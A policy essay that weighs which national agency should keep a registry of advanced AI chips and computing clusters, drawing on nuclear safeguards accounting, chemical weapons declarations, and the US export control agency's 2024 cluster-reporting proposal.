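# Which national agency should keep a registry of AI chips and computing clusters

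## What a compute registry records and what its keeper must do

A compute registry is a national record of advanced AI chips, their owners and locations, and the clusters they form. A government that wants one must make some public body the registry holder, legally responsible for collecting, checking and protecting the records. Three kinds of agency are plausible candidates, though no legislature created any of them to count chips. An export control agency, such as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the US Commerce Department, licenses foreign sales of goods with both civilian and military uses, including advanced chips. An AI safety institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute or the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is a government body that tests advanced AI models. An energy regulator or energy statistics agency, such as the Energy Information Administration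 (EIA) in the US Department of Energy, works with figures on how much power the country produces and who uses it.

### Why governments want the records

An AI chip is a processor that does the arithmetic of machine learning, mostly multiplying and adding large blocks of numbers, much faster than an ordinary processor. Many researchers use the H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, as a standard unit for measuring computing power. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster is a group of AI chips networked to work on one job. Developers need thousands of chips to train a leading AI model.

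Export control is the most immediate reason to keep track of AI chips. The US has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but a seller who checks the buyer at the time of sale may not know where the chip is a year later. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The tenfold range suggests that nobody has counted them closely. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

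Regulators who want to oversee the largest training runs need to know who can carry one out. They measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations, and treat runs above some total as deserving extra scrutiny. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, defends this approach by arguing that governments often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained, or even released. The size of a cluster determines how long a run takes. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, an H100 performs roughly 10^15 useful operations per second. At that rate, 100,000 of them would reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in a former US executive order, in about twelve days, while 1,000 would need more than three years. Regulating by computing power assumes that it will keep driving progress, and Belfield concedes that better algorithms or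 advances in training across distant sites would weaken the case.

The third use is hypothetical. If states ever agree to limit AI development, each will have to declare the chips and clusters it holds. Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty under which each party would submit a register of its clusters within 120 days, update it at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens a chip registry to nuclear material accounting and rates it as feasible in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories worldwide could make chips of the relevant generations in 2023.

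### Chip records, cluster records and their units

A registry needs two kinds of entry. A chip record covers a chip or a batch of chips and gives the model, the quantity or serial number, the owner, the location and any transfers. A cluster record covers a group of networked chips and gives the site, the operator, the total computing capacity and the main users. Scher and colleagues' proposed register also describes the connections between the chips, while *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) adds the full ownership history and the owner's declared use.

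Registering only clusters would be cheaper than registering chips, since there are far fewer of them, but easier to evade, because a developer can spread a training run over several sites, each too small to report. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give this as one reason to track chips rather than data centres. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) adds that a scattered system is less efficient than a single cluster and so needs more chips in total, which makes it harder to hide from a registry that covers most chips. But chips are harder to track than clusters, because factories make millions of them a year and, as Al Ramiah and colleagues note, they are easy to carry. Scher and colleagues do not call for registering every loose chip, because they expect few to be missing once states have catalogued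 the clusters. That seems a reasonable assumption for a first registry, though a patient developer could still gather unregistered chips.

The keeper also needs a rule for which chips count. US export controls use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

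TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the numbers it processes. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations per second, in trillions. The formula doubles it because each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which the industry counts as two operations. An H100 can do 494.5 trillion of these computations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 989 trillion operations, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824. A chip that did twice as many operations on numbers half as long would get the same score. For a data-centre chip, a TPP of 4,800 triggers the widest of the US licence requirements, as does 1,600 if the chip packs that performance into a small area. A cluster's capacity is the sum of its chips' TPPs, so sixteen H100s have a capacity of 253,184.

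A second measure of a cluster is its IT design capacity, the electrical power a data centre is built to supply to its computing equipment, excluding cooling. One H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts for the chips alone. A site of that size is a large load, an electricity customer big enough for grid operators to track individually, usually at tens of megawatts or more. A thousand H100s draw 0.7 megawatts, too little to stand out from ordinary customers. Scher and colleagues rate power monitoring as somewhat useful for finding domestic clusters of 10,000 H100s or more and give it no rating for smaller ones. They rate compulsory reporting as very useful for clusters as small as 16 H100s.

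### Who knows where a chip is

To make an H100, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates the processor to Nvidia's design, and a packaging plant joins it to its memory. At this point the companies have exact counts, but BIS has only partial information. Under BIS's 2025 rules, a factory that wants to export an advanced chip must presume that it is a controlled data-centre chip unless a trusted designer's datasheet or a low transistor count shows otherwise. For some designers, the factory must also report information about the chip to BIS.

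Nvidia then sells the chip, often through a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro, and each party keeps its invoices. If the server is going abroad, the exporter may need a licence from BIS and will have to describe the shipment and the recipient. For licensed sales to China, a January 2026 BIS rule in the Federal Register caps total shipments of a product at half the volume shipped to US customers for domestic use, so BIS also has a reason to ask for the domestic figure. But if an American company buys the chip for an American data centre, BIS receives no licence application because nothing is exported.

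Once installed, a chip becomes part of a cluster, and the operator knows which rack and network it sits in. The chip's owner, the building's landlord and the customer who rents the computing time may be three different companies, and the operator may be the only one that deals with all of them. The local utility can tell from its meter reading and connection agreement how much power the site takes, but not whether H100s or other machines are using it.

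Chips become harder to trace once they are resold. Later owners can sell them to one another, sometimes through a broker, without telling Nvidia or anyone in government. This is beginning to change. Nvidia announced in late 2026 that it would require certain cloud companies outside the US to use its location-tracking technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. If the technology works, Nvidia may know where a chip is before any public agency does.

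When a chip fails, only its owner and perhaps a recycler know. A registry that didn't record failures would slowly fill with chips that no longer exist, and repairers could return some supposedly broken chips to use. Scher and colleagues therefore count a broken chip as working until officials certify its destruction.

So most of the information exists, but it is scattered among private companies. Belfield would bring it together by having producers, sellers and resellers report every transfer, from fabrication to destruction. He thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin with. But his list includes no server makers or brokers, and chips are most likely to go missing in their hands. Scher and colleagues want sales records from many more companies, including Nvidia's competitors and the main server makers. For chips already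 in use, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a census based on chipmakers' records. It argues that the census would easily achieve very high coverage, since a few multinational companies hold the vast majority of the chips in a limited number of large data centres.

### Five tasks and four tests

Whoever holds the registry has five things to do.

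1. Compel reports. Companies have little commercial reason to declare their chips, and a company with something to hide has good reason not to.
2. Check the reports. Suppose that an operator declares 20,000 H100s at a site with 60 megawatts of IT design capacity. The chips account for 14 megawatts. The rest may be other servers or room for growth, but somebody has to ask, and sometimes to go and look. Belfield expects random audits to be enough, because a cluster fit for a leading training run contains so many chips.
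3. Protect secrets. The complete file would show where every large AI company keeps its hardware, who its customers are and how fast it is growing. Fear of losing trade secrets led the US pharmaceutical industry to lobby against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s, as Belfield recalls.
4. Act on false or missing reports, through fines, refused licences, seizures or prosecution.
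5. Vouch for the totals abroad, if other governments are to rely on them.

These tasks suggest four tests for a candidate agency: access to data, technical expertise, enforcement reach and independence. Access to data matters for the first two tasks, because an agency that already receives sales, shipment or electricity records can compare new reports with them. Technical expertise matters mainly for checking. Staff must be able to classify a new chip, judge whether a declared cluster makes sense, and notice when two sites are in effect one. The agency needs enforcement reach to compel reports and punish false ones. This depends on its legal powers and whom they cover, since an agency may have strong powers over exporters and none over a company that buys chips at home. Protecting secrets and vouching for totals depend largely on independence.

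An agency can be independent in some ways and not in others. Independence from industry means that the keeper can challenge a company without losing the cooperation it depends on, which is hard for any body that relies on companies to provide information voluntarily. Independence from ministers matters most for the totals. A government might prefer a low figure before a negotiation, or want to use a company's records in a trade dispute. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that governments may be able to induce companies to falsify their records, and ministers could presumably put pressure on an agency that takes their instructions even more easily.

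An agency's other missions can also conflict with keeping the registry. An export control agency decides licences and builds enforcement cases, so a company may treat each question from it as the start of an investigation. A safety institute wants developers to hand over models for testing and may not want to fine them at the same time. A statistics agency often works under statistical confidentiality, a legal rule that it may use data only for statistics and not against the respondent. This rule encourages candid answers and protects secrets, but it also prevents the agency from acting on a false report about a particular cluster. Better management would not remove this conflict. A government has to choose which records it will use for penalties and tell companies beforehand.

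### What the proposals say about the keeper

Recent papers on compute governance describe in detail what to record but are vague about who should record it. Belfield, who builds on earlier proposals for a chip registry, would have companies notify the US government but does not name an agency within it. Scher and Thiergart would have data centre operators report to domestic regulators but do not say which ones. Scher and colleagues refer throughout to "domestic authorities", and they list tracking AI chips among the steps governments could take today without saying who should do it.

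These papers are mostly about agreements between states, where a national government looks like a single actor. Leaving out which agency would do the work is still a problem. In Scher and colleagues' proposal, domestic authorities require reports, obtain sales records, inspect buildings, monitor electricity use and run sting operations against smugglers, and it is hard to think of an existing agency that does all of this.

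Al Ramiah and colleagues come closest to saying who should do this work. They would give the registry to a new international body, which might have no formal power over states, and have national customs agencies inspect shipments and seize undeclared chips. Technical agencies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the parent of CAISI, would help define which chips count. A single country could also divide the tasks among its institutions according to what each can do. But the international body does not exist yet, and the proposal does not settle which national agency would keep the records until it does.

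US lawmakers have made a more specific proposal, but it is narrower than a registry. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Cotton Introduces Bill to Safeguard Advanced AI Chips*, the Commerce Department would require export-controlled chips to have a way to verify their location, and exporters would have to tell BIS if their chips had been diverted or tampered with. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which Congress had yet to pass. If the bill became law, BIS would be the natural keeper of records on chips that leave the country. But the reporting duty applies to exporters, so it would not cover a cluster that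 an American company builds in the US with chips it bought there.

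## Who keeps the national accounts under nuclear and chemical weapons treaties

Governments already keep national accounts of uranium and plutonium, and the agencies responsible for them are the closest existing equivalent to an agency that would keep a compute registry. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons must account for their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to check. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, similarly requires countries to make declarations about chemical plants. In the US, chemical companies send the information for these declarations to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, even if they have never exported anything.

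### From the plant's books to the inspector

The IAEA's 1972 model agreement requires each country to set up a state system of accounting and control, which records the country's nuclear material and reports it to the IAEA. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints the agreement.

The records begin with the plant operator. The state divides its nuclear sites into material balance areas, zones in which the operator can track everything that enters and leaves. For each batch, the operator writes down what the material is, when it moved, and where it came from or went. From time to time the operator also measures everything in the area, an exercise known as a physical inventory. The gap between the books and the measured stock is the material unaccounted for:

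Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant begins the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 35. Its books should show 105. If the operator then measures 104.6, 0.4 kilograms are missing from the count. Theft could explain the gap, but so could plutonium stuck in pipes or measurement error. The operator therefore has to estimate the measurement error, so that inspectors can judge whether it alone could explain the gap.

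The operator sends its figures to the national authority, which reports to the IAEA. The authority's first report lists all the material covered by the agreement and is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. After that, the authority reports each month's changes within 30 days of the month's end, and a full balance within 30 days of each physical inventory. If it suspects a loss above an agreed limit, it must report without delay. The IAEA builds its own inventory from these reports and sends the state a statement of it twice a year.

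Inspectors then compare the reports with the plant's records, and the records with the material itself. They can take measurements, have samples analysed and, where the state has agreed, attach seals. On routine visits they may go only to agreed points in the plant. The IAEA usually gives a day's or a week's notice of these visits, but it can make some of them unannounced and at random.

The IAEA's model agreement also caps the time inspectors may spend at a site. For plants with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5%, the cap is normally 30 × √E person-days a year. E is the plant's stock or annual throughput, whichever is greater, measured in "effective kilograms". A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For most uranium, the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 100 kilograms count as 81 at 90% enrichment but only 0.25 at 5%. A plant with 400 effective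 kilograms can receive up to 600 person-days of inspection a year, and one with 1,600 can receive up to 1,200. The effective kilogram is roughly comparable to TPP for chips, since both put different items on one scale according to how much they matter.

The agreement protects secrets in ways that a compute registry could copy. The IAEA may ask only for the minimum information it needs. A state can keep sensitive designs on its own premises and have inspectors read them there, instead of sending the designs to Vienna. It can also ask for a separate balance area around a commercially sensitive process, so that inspectors can check what goes in and comes out. Similarly, an inspector could count the chips entering and leaving a data hall without learning what the customer is training there.

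### What the IAEA asks of the national authority

The model agreement lets each state choose its own authority. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Practices Guide on Establishing and Maintaining State Safeguards Infrastructure* (2018), which is not legally binding, recommends that the authority have the power to license and inspect anyone who holds nuclear material, and to enforce the terms of the licence. The guide treats licences as one of a state's most important tools because they let the authority make reporting a condition of holding the material.

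The guide recommends that the authority be independent of the bodies it regulates, so a reactor operator should not also run the national account. It also recommends placing the authority high in government, perhaps under the prime minister's office or parliament in a country with nuclear facilities. The authority's independence depends partly on who appoints and dismisses its leaders, and partly on whether it has its own experts and a reliable budget. Under the model agreement, the IAEA considers whether operators are functionally independent of the state system when it decides how intensively to inspect, so a state that lets operators run its accounts may get more inspections.

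Such an authority can be small. The IAEA guide includes a survey of five countries, whose authorities each had two to five operational staff working on safeguards, none of whom spent more than about 60% of their time on it. An authority with five such staff oversaw eight facilities with some 21,350 batches of material. These countries had modest nuclear programmes, and the operators did most of the measuring, but the survey suggests that central bookkeeping needs few people if the law makes holders do their share of the work. Authorities can also borrow scientists from research institutes and other technical bodies, so the registry holder might not have to employ every chip expert it needs.

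The guide favors a single authority for all safeguards work, because the same staff can then deal with each licensee on every matter. For states that divide the work among several bodies, it recommends only that those bodies coordinate.

### Australia, Britain and the United States

Australia handles several treaties through one office. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office, part of the foreign affairs portfolio, issues permits for nuclear material and reports to the IAEA. It is also the national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention and the treaty banning nuclear tests. Much of the work is the same across these treaties: issuing permits, collecting declarations and accompanying foreign inspectors. A separate agency regulates radiation safety. The office's head holds a statutory post but answers to the foreign minister, so the office is more independent of industry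 than of government. A combined office is also easier to run in Australia, which has no nuclear power stations, than it would be in the US.

Britain gave the job to its nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, a public corporation outside any ministry. Until the end of 2020, the European body Euratom ran safeguards accounting for British sites. Brexit meant Britain needed its own system, and the UK government (2018) concluded a new agreement with the IAEA that lists such a system among the components of international safeguards. The regulator already oversaw safety and security at the same sites, so it knew the operators and had inspectors with access. No agency that might keep the chip registry has a similar advantage with data centres.

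The United States divides responsibility for nuclear material between two agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses companies, universities and other civilian holders. The Department of Energy owns the government's material and runs the weapons laboratories and plants. Civilian and government holders report to the same database, the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System, which dates from 1965. The NRC co-sponsors the database, and the department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) manages it and describes it as the American state system of accounting and control.

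The Code of Federal Regulations' *General Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* apply to any civilian holder of a gram or more of plutonium or of the uranium isotopes that matter for weapons. A licensee who transfers that much must report it by the end of the next working day, and the recipient must report within ten days of receipt. The database therefore contains two reports of each domestic transfer, which can be compared. Each licensee must also file a balance at least once a year, resolve any discrepancy within 30 days of the NRC's notice, and report a theft or loss within an hour of discovering it.

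*Management of Accountable Nuclear Material*, by Rubenstone, Tabatabai and Hembree, describes the work of running the database. Staff process more than half a million records a year and produce nearly 10,000 reports. Software catches wrong codes and formats, then analysts review each submission and contact the site if something is inconsistent. Some government sites still send electronic copies of old paper forms, which analysts may have to retype. The paper also raises concerns about ageing software and the retirement of experienced staff.

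Sharing the database has itself required management. GAO, the congressional auditor, recommended an interagency committee to oversee plans for the database, and the Energy Department set one up and chaired it. The committee first met in June 1985, about twenty years after the database began operating.

Having a committee did not keep the records accurate. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Regulatory Improvements to the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System* (2008), the Energy Department's inspector general found in 2001 that the department could not fully account for material it had lent or leased to licensees. The NRC's inspector general then raised similar doubts about the database. The NRC asked every account holder for a current inventory, visited some of them, and found that licensees had not updated their figures for years or even decades.

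A badly drawn threshold caused this. Licensees had to report any transfer of a gram or more, but only those authorised to hold more than 350 grams had to report their stock every year. Small holders seldom sent or received anything, and in time their staff forgot about the database, which kept showing balances that nobody had confirmed. From 2009 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission lowered the threshold for yearly reports to one gram, which brought in about 200 more licensees. The commission admitted that such small amounts posed little security risk, but said that a database with unconfirmed entries was no longer much use for checking anything.

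The American arrangement also departs from the IAEA's advice, because the Energy Department is a major holder of nuclear material and also manages the national account. IAEA inspections are only a limited check. The US, a recognised nuclear weapon state, accepts safeguards voluntarily, and Rubenstone and colleagues report that the IAEA has selected four commercial sites for limited safeguards and one government facility for full safeguards.

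### The declarations that BIS already collects

BIS has kept its own treaty records for more than two decades. Its 1999 Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations require American plants to declare their work with listed chemicals above certain amounts. For widely used chemicals such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics and was once a battlefield gas, plants must declare production of more than 30 tonnes a year. For more dangerous chemicals the threshold may be a tonne, a kilogram or, for nerve agents and their closest precursors, 100 grams in total. BIS checks the declarations, and the State Department, as the US national authority, sends the national declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons.

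When the organisation picks an American plant to inspect, BIS notifies the company and leads the government team that accompanies the inspectors. The team helps the company prepare and tries to keep the inspectors from seeing trade secrets. If the owner refuses entry, BIS can ask a court for a warrant. The 1998 act behind the regulations shields confidential business information from public-records requests, but law enforcement agencies can still obtain it. Companies that file with BIS therefore do not get a statistics agency's promise that their data will be kept from law enforcement.

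The act set civil penalties of up to $25,000 for obstructing an inspection and $5,000 for failing to keep or submit records, and the government has since raised both for inflation. Knowing violations can also lead to a year in prison. Fines this small would matter little to the owner of a large cluster, since even sixteen H100s cost about a hundred times the original $5,000.

BIS does similar work under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives the IAEA more information and access than the 1972 model. Many countries adopted such protocols after inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme. The American one took effect in 2009. BIS's regulations require declarations from companies and researchers outside the NRC's jurisdiction who, for instance, make parts for uranium centrifuges or study enrichment without using nuclear material. If the IAEA asks to visit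 one of these places, BIS arranges the visit and accompanies the inspectors. Violators face civil penalties of up to $25,000, again before adjustment for inflation, and up to five years in prison.

BIS's treaty work is better evidence that it could keep the registry than its export licensing is. It shows that BIS can run a compulsory domestic reporting system, escort inspectors and handle trade secrets, provided that Congress passes a law for the purpose. Neither existing law covers chips. The chemical declarations are also more like cluster records than chip records, because they describe a plant and its yearly quantities and do not track each drum from one owner to the next.

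### Separating regulation from promotion

BIS belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American exports. Two countries reorganised their nuclear regulators because of the same conflict between regulation and promotion.

The US Atomic Energy Commission, founded in 1946, came to both promote and regulate nuclear power. Critics argued that it could not fairly judge the safety of reactors it wanted companies to build. In 1974 Congress abolished it, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and weapons work to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. The NRC owns no nuclear material, according to its *Material Control and Accounting*. The NRC's five members serve fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to one party.

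The break-up shows that a government can take regulation away from an agency that promotes the industry without splitting the records, since both successor agencies kept using the same database. It is much weaker evidence that independence improves records. The gaps that auditors found after 2000 developed under an independent regulator, and came from the reporting rules and lapsed contact with small holders. The reform also did not insulate the NRC from the president. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its members, Christopher Hanson, years before Hanson's term was due to end.

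Japan took nuclear safety regulation away from its economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power, after the Fukushima disaster of March 2011. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2012 that the industry had captured its regulators. That September the government opened the Nuclear Regulation Authority, a five-member commission attached to the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints the members with parliament's consent. In 2024 the authority refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart, its first refusal under the stricter rules that followed the disaster.

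The refusal suggests that the authority can say no to a power company, though the stricter rules may explain this as much as the new structure does. It shows little about record-keeping. Fukushima exposed failures of safety regulation, not of nuclear accounting. The education and science ministry handled the accounting at the time, and the new authority took it over only in 2013. The IAEA guide mentions an unnamed country that moved its authority from a trade and energy ministry to an environment ministry. The guide says this made the authority more independent of the nuclear industry, but not whether the accounts improved.

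These cases support keeping the holder of a compute registry separate from officials whose job is to help chipmakers sell chips. They do not show that separation would be enough to protect the registry's totals from political pressure.

### How far chips resemble plutonium

Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material in one respect, because they have serial numbers and can be counted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission compares nuclear accounting to a bank account but points out that nuclear material, unlike money, cannot be counted, only weighed and tested. If a cluster's books show 20,000 chips and 19,990 are in the racks, ten are missing, whereas nuclear material that seems to be missing may be stuck in a pipe.

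Inspectors would not need to check every chip in the record. If 5% of the chips in the record were missing, a random check of 60 entries would find at least one missing chip about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60). But this check tests only what the owner has declared, so it would not find a second cluster that the owner had left out of the record. Nuclear inspectors ran into the same limit in Iraq.

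The biggest difference is that anyone who wants to hold plutonium needs a licence first, while most buyers of AI chips in the US need no licence to own them. The nuclear authority therefore knows whom to ask for reports and can withdraw the licence if they do not arrive. A registry holder would have to find the owners before it could regulate them, and would have no licence to withdraw if they failed to report. The IAEA guide says that unlicensed companies are more complicated to deal with, and recommends public meetings, websites and letters to tell them about their duties. BIS faces the same problem in its work under the Additional Protocol, which makes that work a closer model for a compute registry than the NRC's dealings with its licensees. However, the companies BIS covers are in specialised trades and are probably easier to identify than everyone who might buy a used server.

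Resale makes this harder. Nuclear material moves between a limited number of licensed sites, and both sides report each domestic transfer, whereas a chip can change hands unreported. Requiring both parties to report would help if one of them were honest, but not if they colluded. The nuclear rules do offer a useful principle for chips that fail. Under the model agreement, used-up or diluted material stays in the accounts until the IAEA determines that it no longer matters. Scher and colleagues' rule for broken chips follows the same logic.

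The American database is perhaps the most useful warning. Holders were licensed and had to report transfers, but the database still gradually became inaccurate because small holders with nothing to report dropped out of contact. A compute registry built only on sales reports could fail in the same way, and it would have many more small holders. Asking each owner to confirm its stock once a year would cost more, but without it the agency keeping the registry could not distinguish an owner that still had its chips from one that had sold them without reporting it.

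## The US export control agency's 2024 proposal to collect cluster reports

In September 2024 BIS proposed that anyone in the United States who was building or buying a very large AI cluster should report it every quarter. This is the closest the country has come to a domestic registry of clusters. BIS collects chemical declarations under an act that Congress passed for the purpose, but it based the AI reports on an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before companies had filed any quarterly reports.

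### An industrial survey instead of an export rule

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models" and from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. Dual-use foundation models are general-purpose AI models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Anyone reporting a cluster would have to disclose its existence, location and computing power. This would have created a basic record of each cluster's site, operator and capacity, but not its main users.

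Export licensing does not cover domestic purchases, so BIS relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Section 705 of the act lets the president demand reports, inspect premises and records, and take sworn testimony. The section expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. A 2012 executive order delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it on to BIS.

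BIS had long used the power to survey industries, often for the Defense Department or NASA, asking about employment, suppliers, finances and production. On 26 January 2024 it sent a compulsory survey to companies it believed were developing the models in question, or planning to. The proposal BIS published in the Federal Register (2024) on 11 September would have turned this one-off survey into a standing duty to report and extended it to holders of clusters.

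The reporting requirement would have covered US citizens, permanent residents, anyone else in the country, and organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches. So an American company would have had to report a cluster its foreign branch ran, but apparently not one owned by a subsidiary registered under foreign law.

### Quarterly notices, then questions

Companies would have emailed BIS a notice on the 15th of January, April, July and October. Each notice would list any large cluster the company was acquiring or developing, or planned to within six months of the notice's due date, and any training run of more than 10^26 operations. BIS would then send detailed questions. The company would have 30 days to answer them, 14 days to resubmit any incomplete answers, and seven days to provide any clarification BIS requested.

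The six-month look-ahead is an advantage over sales records because BIS could have learned of a cluster before the operator switched it on, and could have asked about it while the company was still installing the chips.

The draft was less clear about clusters that already existed. Its text applied to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, while the executive order also covered simply possessing one. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row, after which it could stop filing. Under a literal reading, a company could finish a cluster, leave it unchanged for seven quarters and then stop reporting while the cluster was still running. BIS's commentary on the draft suggests otherwise, since it refers to companies that "possess" clusters and says they must keep filing for as long as they meet the requirements. BIS would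 have needed to settle this in a final rule. A cluster registry with this gap could have lost track of much larger holders than the small ones that dropped out of the US nuclear database in much the same way.

The questions were also poorly suited to a registry. The draft listed four topics that BIS had to ask about: the training of models and its security, who held the finished models' weights (the numerical parameters that make up a model), the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, and other matters of safety or national security. A cloud company that rented out its cluster and trained nothing would have had little to report on most of these. The list left out the location and computing power of clusters, although the draft mentioned them when it summarised the order. BIS could have added them, and the order required it to collect them. BIS did not propose to ask for chip models,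 serial numbers or the names of a cluster's customers, so it would have had little information about each cluster and no chip records.

### Which clusters would have counted

The proposal covered clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, roughly that of 100,000 H100s working on 16-bit numbers. A cluster's machines also had to be connected, directly or through one another, by data-centre networking faster than 300 gigabits per second.

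Unlike TPP, the proposed threshold did not adjust for the bit length of the numbers. If a cluster's chips ran twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, its measured performance would be twice as high on 8-bit numbers. The draft did not specify which length to use, so two companies with identical clusters could have disagreed about whether they had to report.

The executive order had used a slightly different definition, which required all the machines to be in a single data centre and networked at 100 gigabits per second. BIS dropped the single data centre requirement, which would have made it harder to avoid reporting by spreading a cluster over neighbouring buildings. But it also raised the required network speed, which would have exempted clusters with slower connections.

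The threshold was high enough that a cluster just meeting it could complete a reportable training run in under twelve days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Request for Comment on BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (2024). The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, suggested that 10^19 might be a better threshold, because a cluster of that size would need about 116 days. Both figures assume that the chips run at their theoretical peak, and real training runs take longer. A company using a cluster just below the threshold would still have had to report the training run itself, so the high threshold mattered most for a developer willing to hide the run.

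BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology firms. The range is strangely wide given that BIS had surveyed the leading developers less than eight months earlier, though the agency may have been keeping their answers confidential.

### The case for BIS as keeper

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) supported its proposal mainly by citing its experience. In *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), BIS head Alan Estevez said that the reports would build on the bureau's long history of surveying the defence industry.

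The Future of Life Institute wanted BIS to go much further and create a registry of every large aggregation of advanced chips in the country, including the individual processors in each cluster. It argued that developers often train models on chips that other companies own, so a government that questions only developers will miss much of the hardware. It therefore wanted chipmakers to report large sales and identify the buyers, and data centres to report the number and models of their chips. Companies that resold many chips would also report those sales, and developers would report which hardware they had used for a reportable training run. BIS could then compare the reports. If a chipmaker reported selling 30,000 chips to a data centre that declared only 20,000, BIS could ask about the other 10,000.

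The institute also wanted BIS to check the reports against the chips themselves. Sellers would first ask customers where their chips were. Within a year, they would have to verify the answers by measuring how long a chip took to reply to a coded message. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The institute thought existing chips would need a firmware update at most.

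Convergence Analysis, a research group, also chose BIS in *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (2024), but proposed starting with chips rather than clusters. Manufacturers would register each high-end chip, and owners would report transfers. Nvidia and AMD had more than 95% of the market, so BIS would at first need only two or three sellers to cooperate. The group expected such a registry to reduce smuggling quickly. It was more sceptical than the Future of Life Institute about on-chip security features, which it thought would be hard to implement and could probably be bypassed.

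Registering chips would be harder than it looks, even though few companies sell them. Convergence Analysis notes that most other chip designers keep their chips and sell computing time on them. A registry of sales would miss these chips, but reports from cluster owners would include them. Tracking chips abroad would be harder still, because BIS would have to expand the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to some foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Convergence Analysis expected allies to object to this expansion as American surveillance.

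These arguments show that BIS could plausibly keep the registry, but not that it is the best choice. The institute was responding to BIS's own request for comments and had no reason to compare it with other agencies. Convergence Analysis offered BIS as an example of a reasonable policy in a report largely about enforcing export controls. It also warned that BIS was "severely underfunded" and might be unable to enforce a registry without more money, which a president usually cannot provide without Congress. The shortage would probably not have stopped BIS from reading quarterly notices from 15 companies, since national nuclear authorities manage their accounts with a handful of staff. It is a more serious problem for a registry that tracks individual chips through resale.

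### Objections to the proposal

The Defense Production Act does not obviously allow this kind of reporting. Congress wrote the act to keep industry ready to supply the national defence, and a standing duty to report AI safety tests looks more like regulation than an industrial survey. BIS argued that makers of military vehicles, signals-intelligence equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI, so the government needed to know how many companies had the models and hardware that defence suppliers might want, and whether the models were reliable and secure.

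That argument is more convincing for clusters than for models, because industrial surveys often measure how much a country can produce, and a count of large clusters is close to that. The argument weakens as the registry grows. A court might accept that defence planners need to know where the biggest clusters are but doubt that they need a record of every resale of a used chip. A government that wanted the records mainly to catch smugglers or verify a treaty would find it even harder to defend them as a study of defence production.

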